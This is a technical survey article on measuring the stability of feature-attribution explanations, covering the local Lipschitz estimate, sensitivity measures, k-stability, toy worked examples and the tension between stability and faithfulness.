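# Local Lipschitz and relative stability measures for explanation methods

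## Why an explanation can change when the input barely does

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It is a vector with one number per input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income), and each number measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. The procedure that produces the vector is called an explanation method. People who use attributions to debug a classifier or justify a credit decision usually want them to stay nearly the same when the input changes by a negligible amount, and since 2018 researchers have proposed measures of this stability. They include the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and three relative measures, which use percent changes and divide by the change in the input, in a hidden layer or in the output. A high score counts against the explanation,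 but it is less clear that it should when the model behaves differently at the two inputs, since an explanation that didn't change would then be wrong.

Large changes in an explanation are easy to find with small changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for the small alteration to a photograph of a dog that most changed the explanation of an image classifier's prediction. The altered photograph looks the same, and the classifier still predicts a bull mastiff, with a probability that differs by 0.0001, but the explanation looks very different. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target explanation in advance. They then adjusted a picture's pixels step by step to bring its explanation close to the target while holding the model's output nearly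 constant. In this way, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation for a picture of a cat. In tests on 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001.

### The explanation methods

Let f(x) be the score a model gives to the class in question, usually its logit, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability. The simplest explanation is the gradient ∇f(x), whose i-th entry is the rate at which the score changes with feature i. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the feature's value, which for a linear model gives the feature's exact contribution. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each entry by the feature's difference from its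 baseline value, so the entries add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

LIME and SHAP can work without gradients. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the input, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which defines a feature's contribution as the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already present, over every order in which the features could be added. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, so general-purpose versions such as KernelSHAP use only a sample.

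These methods measure different quantities, which affects what counts as an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the model f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Each answer is correct for its baseline.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. Researchers test it in several ways that are not equivalent. Some delete the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the prediction falls. Others compute infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that the attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. An explanation is therefore faithful with respect to a stated quantity, and the size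 of the perturbation matters a great deal. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is about 0.034, which is exactly right for a tiny change in x but useless for explaining the difference between f(1) and f(0), which is about 0.993.

Definitions of stability usually start from Lipschitz continuity. An explanation can be treated as a function φ that takes an input and returns an attribution. It is globally Lipschitz if a single number L exists such that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars denote length. It is locally Lipschitz if, for every input x₀, there are a radius δ > 0 and a number L such that ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ for all x within δ of x₀. Both δ and L may vary with x₀. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer the local version because there is no reason to expect inputs that are far apart to have similar explanations. Either condition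 is weak on its own because it allows an L of a million as well as an L of one, so the size of L is the informative part.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" in a different sense from the Lipschitz and relative measures. It treats an explanation as a selection of features and runs the classifier on those features alone, with the rest masked out. The explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if adding up to r more features never changes the prediction. Its "soft" stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for the classifier to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more features changes the prediction to "coral reef". This test keeps the input fixed and checks whether the prediction changes as features are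 added to the explanation. The Lipschitz and relative measures instead compare explanations before and after a change to the input, so a good result on one kind of test implies nothing about the other.

### An erratic method or a changed model

When φ(x) and φ(x′) differ greatly although x and x′ are close, one possible cause is randomness in the explanation method. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so their output can vary between runs on the same input. Sarpong and Commey reserve the term "method-level instability" for cases where one method with fixed settings ranks the features differently from one run to the next. Drawing more samples reduces this variation. If Shapley values are estimated from M randomly drawn feature orders, the variance falls in proportion to 1/M.

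Running the method again on the same input is therefore an easy first check, though it only detects instability that comes from the method's own randomness. On images, LIME works with patches of neighbouring pixels, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think its sparse, patch-based explanations made it so sensitive to slight noise in handwritten digits. Sensitivity caused by the patches may not show up when the method is rerun on the same image.

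The other possibility is that the model behaves differently at x′, and the explanation changed because it is faithful. This can happen even when the label stays the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small neural network on a synthetic two-class dataset and slightly perturbed one input. The network gave every perturbed copy the original label, but the hidden-layer activations of some copies were far from those of the original and close to those of the opposite class, so the network was computing the same label in a different way. They argue that an explanation should vary between points where the model's behaviour differs, because its purpose is to represent that behaviour.

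In practice the two causes occur together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers on the same two-dimensional data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a two-layer neural network. Since only the classifier changed, it must account for some of the difference. It is harder to say how much, because a linear fit to random samples also becomes noisier when the function it approximates is curved.

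### Steep models and curved models

How much a gradient explanation changes depends on the model's curvature, not its steepness. A model is steep if its output changes a lot under a small input change, which means that its gradient is long. It is curved if its gradient changes a lot under a small input change, whether or not its output does. The function f(x) = 1000x is very steep but has no curvature, because its gradient is 1000 everywhere. Curvature depends on the second derivatives, which for a model with many inputs form a matrix called the Hessian.

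*SAFARI* (2022), a work on evaluating the robustness of explanations, bounds how much a model's loss and the gradient of that loss can change within distance r of an input. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient in that region, the gradient can change by at most K·r, and the loss can change by at most the length of the gradient times r, plus K·r²/2. The bound on the gradient therefore depends on curvature, which K limits, and not on steepness, which is the length of the gradient. Steepness appears only in the bound on the loss, where it dominates when r is small.

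Steepness and curvature often go together in real networks. We can see why in a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a vector of weights and H is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w·x)·w. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that the largest value of |H″| and the length of w control how much this gradient can change. Larger weights make the model steeper, and they also make it more curved unless H is a straight line, in which case H″ is zero and the gradient is constant.

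Training can reduce a network's curvature without reducing its gradient. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers of the same architecture with and without a penalty on curvature, and measured the derivatives of the loss. The standard network had an average gradient length of 19.7 and an average Hessian norm of about 6,060. The low-curvature network had a slightly larger average gradient length, 22.0, but its Hessian norm was about 1,140, less than a fifth as large. Both classified about 77% of test images correctly.

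They also attacked the networks with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. At one attack strength, accuracy fell to 37.6% for the standard network and 39.7% for the low-curvature one, so a large cut in curvature alone did little to steady the predictions. A third network, trained with a penalty on gradient length, was still 61.1% accurate. This fits the idea that steepness governs the output, although the comparison doesn't fully isolate steepness because the penalty also reduced the Hessian norm.

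Multiplying a model's output by 100 makes its gradient and Hessian 100 times larger without changing the shape of the function. Srinivas and colleagues therefore prefer a normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm (plus a small constant to avoid division by zero). On this measure, the low-curvature network scores 69.5 and the standard one 270.9, so the difference between them remains after normalisation.

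### Three small models

Three toy models, built for illustration and not taken from the literature, isolate the model's effect on the explanation. In all three, a positive output means the same label, and the output stays positive throughout, so the predicted class never changes. The explanation is always the exact gradient, calculated by hand without sampling or a baseline, so any change in it comes from the model. The gradient is faithful in the sense that it gives the model's true response to a vanishingly small change in the input at that point.

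| Model | Input moves from → to | Gradient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, c = 1 | 1 → 1.01 | 1 → 1.01 | 0.5 → 0.51005 |
| Quadratic, c = 100 | 1 → 1.01 | 100 → 101 | 50 → 51.005 |
| Ripple | (1, 0.2π) → (1, 0.21π) | (1, 1) → (1, −1) | 1 → 1 |
| Kink | 0.999 → 1.002 | 1 → 3 | 0.999 → 1.006 |

The quadratic model is f(x) = c·x²/2, with c equal to 1 or 100. Its gradient is c·x and its second derivative is c. Setting c to 100 multiplies the whole function by 100, which makes the model steeper and more curved but is only a change of units. Normalised curvature, ignoring the small constant, is 1/x for both values of c, and both versions assign the same label to every input.

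The ripple model is f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, with gradient (1, cos(100·x2)). When x1 is 1 and x2 goes from 0.2π to 0.21π, a distance of about 0.031, the score rises from 1 to 1.01 and returns to 1, while the gradient's second entry goes from 1 to −1. This sign change reflects the model's behavior, since a slight increase in x2 raises the score at the starting point and lowers it at the end point. The model is never steep, because its gradient is never longer than √2, but it is strongly curved. Its second derivative in x2 reaches 100 in size halfway between the two points and is zero at both, so measuring curvature only at the end points would miss this.

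The same effect, on a larger scale, makes the dog-and-cat manipulation possible. Dombrowski and colleagues explain it using the surface of all inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction while the output stays constant. In the ripple model, the surface is a wavy line, and both points lie on it. The exact gradient is faithful to the model only over a very small step. Beyond that, giving x2 as much weight as x1 is misleading, because x2 can never shift the score by more than 0.01 from the value of x1.

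The kink model is f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. It is a network with two hidden units, and the second becomes active as x passes 1, which raises the slope from 1 to 3. The output of a ReLU network is generally made of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where two pieces meet.

The kink model has zero curvature on either side of x = 1, and its second derivative does not exist at that point. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) treats the second derivative at such kinks as a spike of zero width and finite area. The change in a gradient between two points is the integral of the second derivative along the path between them. Here the spike has area 2, which accounts for the gradient's entire jump from 1 to 3. Because the jump happens over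 zero distance, no finite L makes this gradient locally Lipschitz at x = 1.

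## The local Lipschitz estimate and how it is computed

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a number to replace the visual comparison of explanations, which is subjective and impractical when inputs have many features. For an input x and an explanation method φ, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L̂(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Both lengths are Euclidean, and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood. A score of 3 means that, somewhere within that radius, the explanation moves three times as far as the input. It is also the smallest L for which the local Lipschitz condition holds at x with that radius. (The paper prints "argmax", which strictly denotes the point x′ and not the ratio, but it uses the formula as a value.)

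This version assumes that any small change to the input makes sense, which is untrue of categorical data because there are no values between categories. The second version compares x only with other real inputs. Given a sample X, such as the test set, it takes the same maximum over the members of X within ε of x. The paper also suggests this version for data that vary very little in some dimensions, where most perturbed inputs would resemble nothing in the dataset. It takes little compute because it needs only one explanation per member of the sample.

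The authors call the sample version weaker. For the same ε, it can never exceed the first version, because all its comparison points lie inside the ball. In the sample version, an input with no neighbour within ε has no score, and collecting more data can raise the other scores but never lower them. If each category is coded as a 0/1 variable, two records that differ in one of them are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 includes only records that agree on all of them.

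The paper describes the perturbation as too slight to change the prediction much, but neither formula enforces this, so both also include perturbed inputs with a different label. If the method explains whichever class the model predicts, the explanations of x and x′ then concern different classes' scores, so an abrupt change in the explanation is unsurprising. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such pairs by adding the condition that x and x′ have the same label.

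Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that no single value is ideal, and they use the scores only to compare methods. Agarwal and colleagues instead write that the ratio should be close to 1, citing a later paper co-written by Alvarez-Melis. The reason for preferring 1 is unclear. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is a perfectly faithful explanation, and it scores 0 because it equals w everywhere. Gradient times input is also exact for this model, and its score is the largest weight in absolute value, which need not be 1.

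A score of 0 doesn't prove that a method's explanations are good either. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a method giving every input the same explanation, however wrong, would be perfectly stable on the sample version of the measure. Such a method would also be perfectly stable on the ball version.

Some later papers define the measure differently. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) define the function in the numerator as the model's predicted probability, so the ratio would measure the model's steepness. Yet on the same logistic regressions they report scores of 2.17 for LIME, 0.172 for SHAP and 0.191 for a method based on permuting feature values. The printed formula would give every method the same score on a given model, so they presumably computed the ratio from the explanations.

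### Scores of the three small models

The scores for the toy models from the previous section are easy to calculate. Each model's explanation is its exact gradient, so none of the scores below reflects a mistake in the explanation.

For the quadratic model, the gradient is c·x and the ratio is c for every pair of points. The two versions therefore score 1 and 100, although they differ only by a change of units.

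In the ripple model, the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a distance of 2, while the input moves about 0.0314, so the ratio is about 64. A shorter step of about 0.023 from the same starting point gives a higher ratio, about 72. Starting from the midpoint between the two inputs, where the curvature is greatest, the ratio approaches 100 as the step shrinks. The quadratic model with c = 100 has the same score, but a step of 0.01 from x = 1 changes its gradient by only 1%, whereas a step of about 0.03 in the ripple model can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution.

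The kink model's gradient jumps from 1 to 3 as the input goes from 0.999 to 1.002, which gives a ratio of about 667. Moving the endpoint closer to 1 brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 2,000. From a starting point of 0.9999 the limit is 20,000, and it keeps growing as the starting point approaches the kink. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, warn that the ratio can be unbounded for gradient explanations of ReLU networks, which are a common choice. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) criticizes existing notions of stability more generally, because they assume a smooth model and can be problematic for any other kind.

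### Searching for the maximum

For most explanation methods, nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so researchers have to search for it. Many methods are not differentiable from end to end, which rules out gradient ascent on the ratio, and each explanation can take a long time to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which is designed for functions that are slow to evaluate. It calculates the ratio at a few points and fits a statistical model that predicts the ratio elsewhere and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries a point where the prediction is high or very uncertain, updates the model, and repeats until it reaches a set number of evaluations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

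They also searched a box instead of a ball, letting each feature move by up to 0.1, because this is much easier to optimise over. The difference is large when there are many features. With d features, a corner of the box is 0.1·√d from the centre, which is 2.8 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. The box contains the ball, so the maximum over the box is at least as large.

Any search returns the ratio at a point it has tried, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum over the region searched. How far it falls short depends on how many points the search tries. In the kink model, the true limit from 0.999 is 2,000. If we draw points at random within 0.1 of that input and keep the highest ratio, the median result is about 450 with 40 draws and about 1,180 with 200. The same explanation of the same model would typically look more than twice as unstable with 200 draws as with 40.

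Bayesian optimisation should do better than random draws, but it has the same bias, and 200 calls is not many for a search over 784 pixels. Giving LIME and SHAP a fifth of the calls therefore tends to make them look too stable relative to the other methods.

Later users have chosen different settings. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared each input with three noisy copies. They had standardised the numerical features and drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, so a typical copy differed by about one standard deviation in each feature, which is not a small perturbation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, used a radius of 0.1 and attributed a recommendation of 30 samples to the 2018 paper, although the budgets in that paper are 200 and 40 calls. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the region, the search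 and the budget all match.

### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps (the gradient), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

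Their first experiment used standard tabular datasets from the public UCI (University of California, Irvine) repository. They trained a random forest on each dataset and explained its predictions with only LIME and SHAP, because the other methods they compared needed access to gradients or activations. The text gives 200 test points per dataset, but the caption of the results figure gives 100. In an example from the Boston housing data, two nearly identical inputs had considerably different explanations.

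A random forest is poorly suited to this estimate because its output, an average over many decision trees, is constant within small regions and jumps at their borders. SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output minus a fixed base value, so they must jump whenever the output does. If the output of a model with 13 features changes by 0.2, the attribution vector has to move by at least 0.2/√13, or about 0.055. When the two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is therefore at least about 55, and it grows without limit as they approach the border from opposite sides. High scores for SHAP on a random forest are thus partly a result of reporting the model's output correctly.

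For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with mostly categorical features, the authors used the sample version of the measure. The classifier was a logistic regression, and the sample was a test set of about 600 people. They looked for the pair of neighbouring defendants with the largest ratio and showed the two sets of explanations side by side.

The third experiment tested explanations of a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Adding random noise to one digit barely changed the predicted probability, but it changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. The authors then searched for the worst perturbation of each of 100 test digits. These perturbations significantly affected every method, LIME most of all.

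For photographs, the search took too much computation to repeat over a whole dataset, so they ran it on a few images classified by a ResNet. One was the dog from the start of the previous section, whose saliency map changed markedly while the class probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. This is good evidence that an almost constant output does not guarantee a steady gradient. It is little evidence of how common such cases are, because the search was designed to find the worst one.

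The authors concluded that methods which query the model on perturbed inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. The unequal budgets cannot explain this result, since they favour LIME and SHAP. However, the measure is also affected by the different scales of the methods' attributions and by the random sampling in LIME and SHAP, and these might explain the result.

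More recent results suggest that the score partly depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues computed it for SHAP on ten tabular datasets and compared it with aleatoric uncertainty, which is high where examples of different classes overlap. They estimated this uncertainty in three ways. Two of the estimates correlated positively with the Lipschitz score on all ten datasets, though often weakly (rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.56), and the third did so on seven. A plausible reason is that a classifier's output often changes quickly where classes overlap, and the explanation changes with it. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* argued earlier that a high score may only reflect variation in the model's local decision boundary.

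### The effect of units

Both versions of the ratio generally have units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call them unitless. The units cancel only if attributions and inputs have the same units. A gradient has units of output per input, so its Lipschitz ratio has units of output per input squared. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the score by ten, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the features or the relative sizes of their attributions.

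Changing the input's units can even change which method looks more stable. Suppose a model's only feature is income, and we switch from dollars to thousands of dollars, shrinking the neighbourhood's radius to match. The gradient becomes 1,000 times larger and all distances become 1,000 times smaller, so the gradient's score rises by a factor of a million. Gradient times input gives the same attributions in either unit, so its score rises only by a factor of 1,000, because of the smaller distances. If the gradient's score was 100 times smaller than the other method's in dollars, it is 10 times larger in thousands of dollars.

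This undermines the estimate's intended use, which was to compare methods. LIME's coefficients, gradients and Shapley values have no common scale, and the 2018 paper mentions no step that gives them one. When Yeh and colleagues compared methods, they first rescaled every attribution vector to length 1. For the Lipschitz ratio, this removes the effect of multiplying attributions by a constant. The ripple model's ratio for the pair above falls from 64 to about 45, because the two gradients now differ only in direction. With a single feature, however, rescaling leaves only the attribution's sign, so both quadratic models and the kink model would score 0.

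*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proposes a method and evaluates it with the local Lipschitz estimate, among other measures. It reports stability gains of up to four orders of magnitude over Integrated Gradients. The method follows the path from a baseline to the input and divides each change in the model's output among the features. A temperature parameter controls the division. At a low temperature, most of the change goes to the features with the largest gradients, and at a high temperature all features get nearly equal shares.

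An equal division also gives the shortest attribution vector for a given total. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 input values, the vector's length is the total divided by 388. Raising the temperature can therefore lower a Lipschitz score by making the attributions small. Rescaling them to length 1 would not fully correct for this, because equal shares point in the same direction for every input and contain no information about individual features. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the ability to distinguish between features at high temperatures. At the temperature they chose, it was about level with the best alternative in faithfulness tests based on feature rankings (an average lead of 0.44%), so it had not reached that extreme. Yet its stability was on average about 47 times better than that of the next-best method.

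### Explanation methods with random sampling

A more basic defect is that, for a method that draws random samples, the ratio grows without limit as the distance between inputs shrinks. If a single run typically differs from the average of many runs by a distance s, two independent runs differ by about 1.4·s, however close their inputs are. At an input distance of δ, the ratio is then typically at least 1.4·s/δ. With s = 0.01, this is 0.14 at a distance of 0.1, but 14 at a distance of 0.001. At such short distances, the score mostly reflects the size of the noise and the shortest distance the search tried. Taking a maximum increases the effect of the noise because it selects the runs where the noise is most extreme.

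The noise in LIME can be considerable. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on the same prediction from a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. Each run generated 1,000 synthetic points and selected the five most important features, but only three features appeared consistently. The input did not change between runs, so the denominator of the Lipschitz ratio would be zero while the numerator would not.

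Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but slowly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous data are equivalent and robust in expectation, meaning in the limit of infinitely many samples. Actual runs only approach this limit. The noise usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each time the distance is halved, keeping the noise's contribution to the ratio constant requires four times as many samples. Another option is to fix the random seed so that every call uses the same draws. Rerunning the method on the same input then gives the same answer, but the score holds only for those draws.

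It is better to measure the noise separately. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, do this without perturbing the input. They run an explanation method 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores, and rank the features by their average score. They then use the overlap between the distributions to estimate how many places in the ranking can be trusted.

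To compare two features with score distributions p and q, they calculate

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number such that every pair among the top k features has a distance of at least some threshold. They set the threshold at 0.9. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, this means that the averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

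Suppose the top three features have average scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first is 10 standard deviations above the second, but the second is only one above the third. The explanation is 2-stable, because the top two are far enough apart and adding the third brings in a pair that is not. Only the first place is secure, since a single run could easily put the third feature ahead of the second. Multiplying all scores by ten would not change these results, because the averages and the standard deviations would grow by the same factor.

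Conti and colleagues applied the method to 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. When the model was a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for every input in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically identical attributions on every run. LIME and SHAP were both less stable than the other methods in the 2018 experiments, but their sampling noise evidently differs a great deal, at least with the settings Conti and colleagues used.

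A high k does not show that a method is faithful. Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect result by assigning each feature a fixed, distinct number. A faithful method can also get a low k when the true importances are close together. k-stability cannot replace the Lipschitz ratio because it never changes the input, but it can show whether a high ratio is likely to be noise. The Lipschitz framework allows a similar check, which runs the method twice on the same input and compares the difference between the two explanations with the numerator found by the search. If they are about the same size, the search has found mostly noise.

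### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Two related measures avoid the division by distance. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a given radius r of the input:

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean change over points drawn at random from the same neighbourhood.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls the maximum change within a radius the most common stability metric. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* finds no agreement on what to call measures of this kind. It describes, for example, a 2018 measure by Montavon and colleagues that divides by distance, like the local Lipschitz estimate, but sums the absolute changes in the attributions instead of taking the Euclidean length.

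Max-sensitivity is at most r times the Lipschitz maximum over the same neighbourhood. It does not give an upper bound on the Lipschitz maximum, because a small change in the explanation over a tiny distance can still give a huge ratio. Max-sensitivity stays finite whenever the attributions are bounded, even at a kink, which is partly why Yeh and colleagues prefer it. They estimated it from 50 random points per input, letting each feature change by up to 0.1.

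The attributions were rescaled to length 1, so the scores lie between 0 and 2 and correspond to angles. The plain gradient averaged 0.86 on MNIST digits, which is the distance between two unit vectors about 51 degrees apart.

The table gives all three measures for the toy models, computed without rescaling the attributions. Each feature can change by up to 0.1 within the neighbourhood, and average sensitivity weights all points in it equally.

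| Model and starting point | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, c = 1, at 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic, c = 100, at 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Ripple, at (1, 0.2π) | about 72 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Kink, at 0.999 | 2,000 (limit) | 2 | 0.99 |

The kink model has by far the highest Lipschitz score, but its max-sensitivity is only a fifth of the max-sensitivity of the quadratic model with c = 100. Its Lipschitz ratio is high because its gradient changes abruptly, while the sensitivity measures depend only on how much the gradient changes in total. All three measures still increase by a factor of 100 when c does, so not dividing by the distance does not remove the dependence on the scale of the attributions. It also makes the choice of radius more important, because halving r halves both sensitivities of the quadratic models but leaves their Lipschitz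 scores unchanged.

Like the Lipschitz estimate, the estimate of maximum sensitivity is a lower bound that tends to rise as more points are sampled. The estimate of average sensitivity becomes more precise with more points but does not tend to rise, so sampling more points for one explanation method than for another does not favour either. However, a rare but severe change in the explanation hardly affects the average. Sampling noise in the explanation method raises both sensitivity measures. Because neither divides by the distance between inputs, the noise adds a limited amount however small the radius, on average at most about 1.4·s for two runs on the same input.

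## Whether an explanation should be steadier than its model

The local Lipschitz estimate and the sensitivity measures all penalise large changes in the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola justify this by arguing that an explanation can be valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there. They also argue that people can use a robust explanation in place of the model to predict its behaviour at nearby inputs.

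### The argument for stability

These reasons rest on the argument that an explanation is faulty if it changes a lot between nearby inputs. The argument has two premises: similar inputs deserve similar explanations, and an explanation that holds at only one point is useless anywhere else.

Some papers define faithfulness to include the premise that similar inputs should get similar explanations. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), for example, lists this among the criteria for a faithful method. A stability test is then also a test of faithfulness. But this definition would make the exact gradient of the ripple model unfaithful, even though at every point it gives the model's true response to a tiny change. It is clearer to keep stability and faithfulness separate and treat the premise as a claim about models. Two inputs should get similar explanations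 if the model treats them similarly, which a short distance between them does not guarantee.

The premise about usefulness is easier to defend. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns the explanations that language models give of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. We can apply this test to the ripple model, f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, starting from (1, 0.2π). The gradient at that point, (1, 1), predicts that the score will rise by as much as x2 does, while the vector (1, 0) predicts that x2 has no effect. The gradient is more accurate for changes in x2 of up to about 0.019, and (1, 0) is more accurate for all larger ones. After a change of 0.031, the gradient predicts a score of 1.031, but the actual score is about 1.

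A gradient that changes quickly is therefore useful only near the point where it was calculated, but that doesn't make it wrong at that point. Stability doesn't guarantee a wider useful range, since a method that gives every input the same wrong explanation is perfectly stable. A stable explanation can be used in place of the model at nearby inputs only if it is accurate to begin with.

### Same label, different reasoning

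Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, dispute the premise that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They review several ways of evaluating attributions for text classifiers. In one, researchers search for a sentence with nearly the same meaning and the same predicted label as the original but very different attributions. When they find one, they usually conclude that the explanation method is fragile.

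Ju and colleagues use "Logic Trap 3" to describe the mistake of overlooking that attributions may have changed because the model's reasoning changed. In their diagram, lines between inputs and outputs represent the reasoning. One half shows a slightly altered input following a different path to a different output, which counts as a successful attack on the model. The other half shows an altered input following a different path to the original output. A faithful method should give new attributions in both cases, but researchers blame the method when the output stays the same. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning because it reduces a long calculation to one of a few classes. A binary classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time.

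To test whether this happens in practice, Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose reasoning is partly visible, since the reliability of existing attribution methods was the point in dispute. One component selects a few words of the text, and another predicts the label from those words alone. For SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they set it to select 20% of the words. They searched for synonym replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version from which the classifier selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. This rose to 50.5% with 20% replaced.

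A model can keep the same label while using entirely different evidence, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without a deliberate search. The classifier is also unusual because it keeps only two words of a ten-word sentence, and a small change in how it ranks the words can replace both. An ordinary classifier uses every word and may change more gradually. On a second task, where the classifier kept 40% of the words, the selections overlapped more. With 10% of the words replaced, the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.43 and 0.52 on two test sets, compared with 0.32 for SST-2. Selecting only two words in ten may therefore exaggerate the effect, although the different task could also explain the higher overlap.

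Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection to the local Lipschitz estimate, which they think implicitly assumes that the model behaves the same way at similar inputs. Their example, described earlier, uses the circles dataset, whose two classes form concentric rings, and a two-layer network with 100 units. Some perturbed copies of an input keep its label, but their hidden-layer activations, or embeddings, lie close to those of the other class.

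This is good evidence that an unchanged label can hide a change in the model, but it doesn't show that an unchanged output can. If the network computes its logit as a weighted sum of the hidden activations, copies with activations close to the other class's will also tend to have logits close to that class's. These copies may lie near the decision boundary, and the change would then be visible in the output too. The ripple model shows that an unchanged output can also hide a change, because one entry of its gradient changes sign between two points with exactly the same score.

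For some models, it is possible to prove that stability and faithfulness conflict. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, call an explanation locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all x′ near x,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ c·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The explanation must therefore change by at least a fixed fraction of the change in the output. Suppose the model jumps at x, so that some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least η. Their explanations must then differ from φ(x) by at least c·η, so no locally faithful explanation can be stable at x. SHAP satisfies the condition with c = 1/√d for d features, so its high Lipschitz scores on random forests, discussed earlier, are a special case.

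The condition is too narrow as a general definition of faithfulness. The gradient of a linear model is exactly right everywhere, but it fails the condition because it stays constant while the output changes. The two ripple inputs have equal outputs, so the condition would let the explanation stay the same even though the gradient changes. The condition suits explanations that divide the output among the features, not those that give rates of change.

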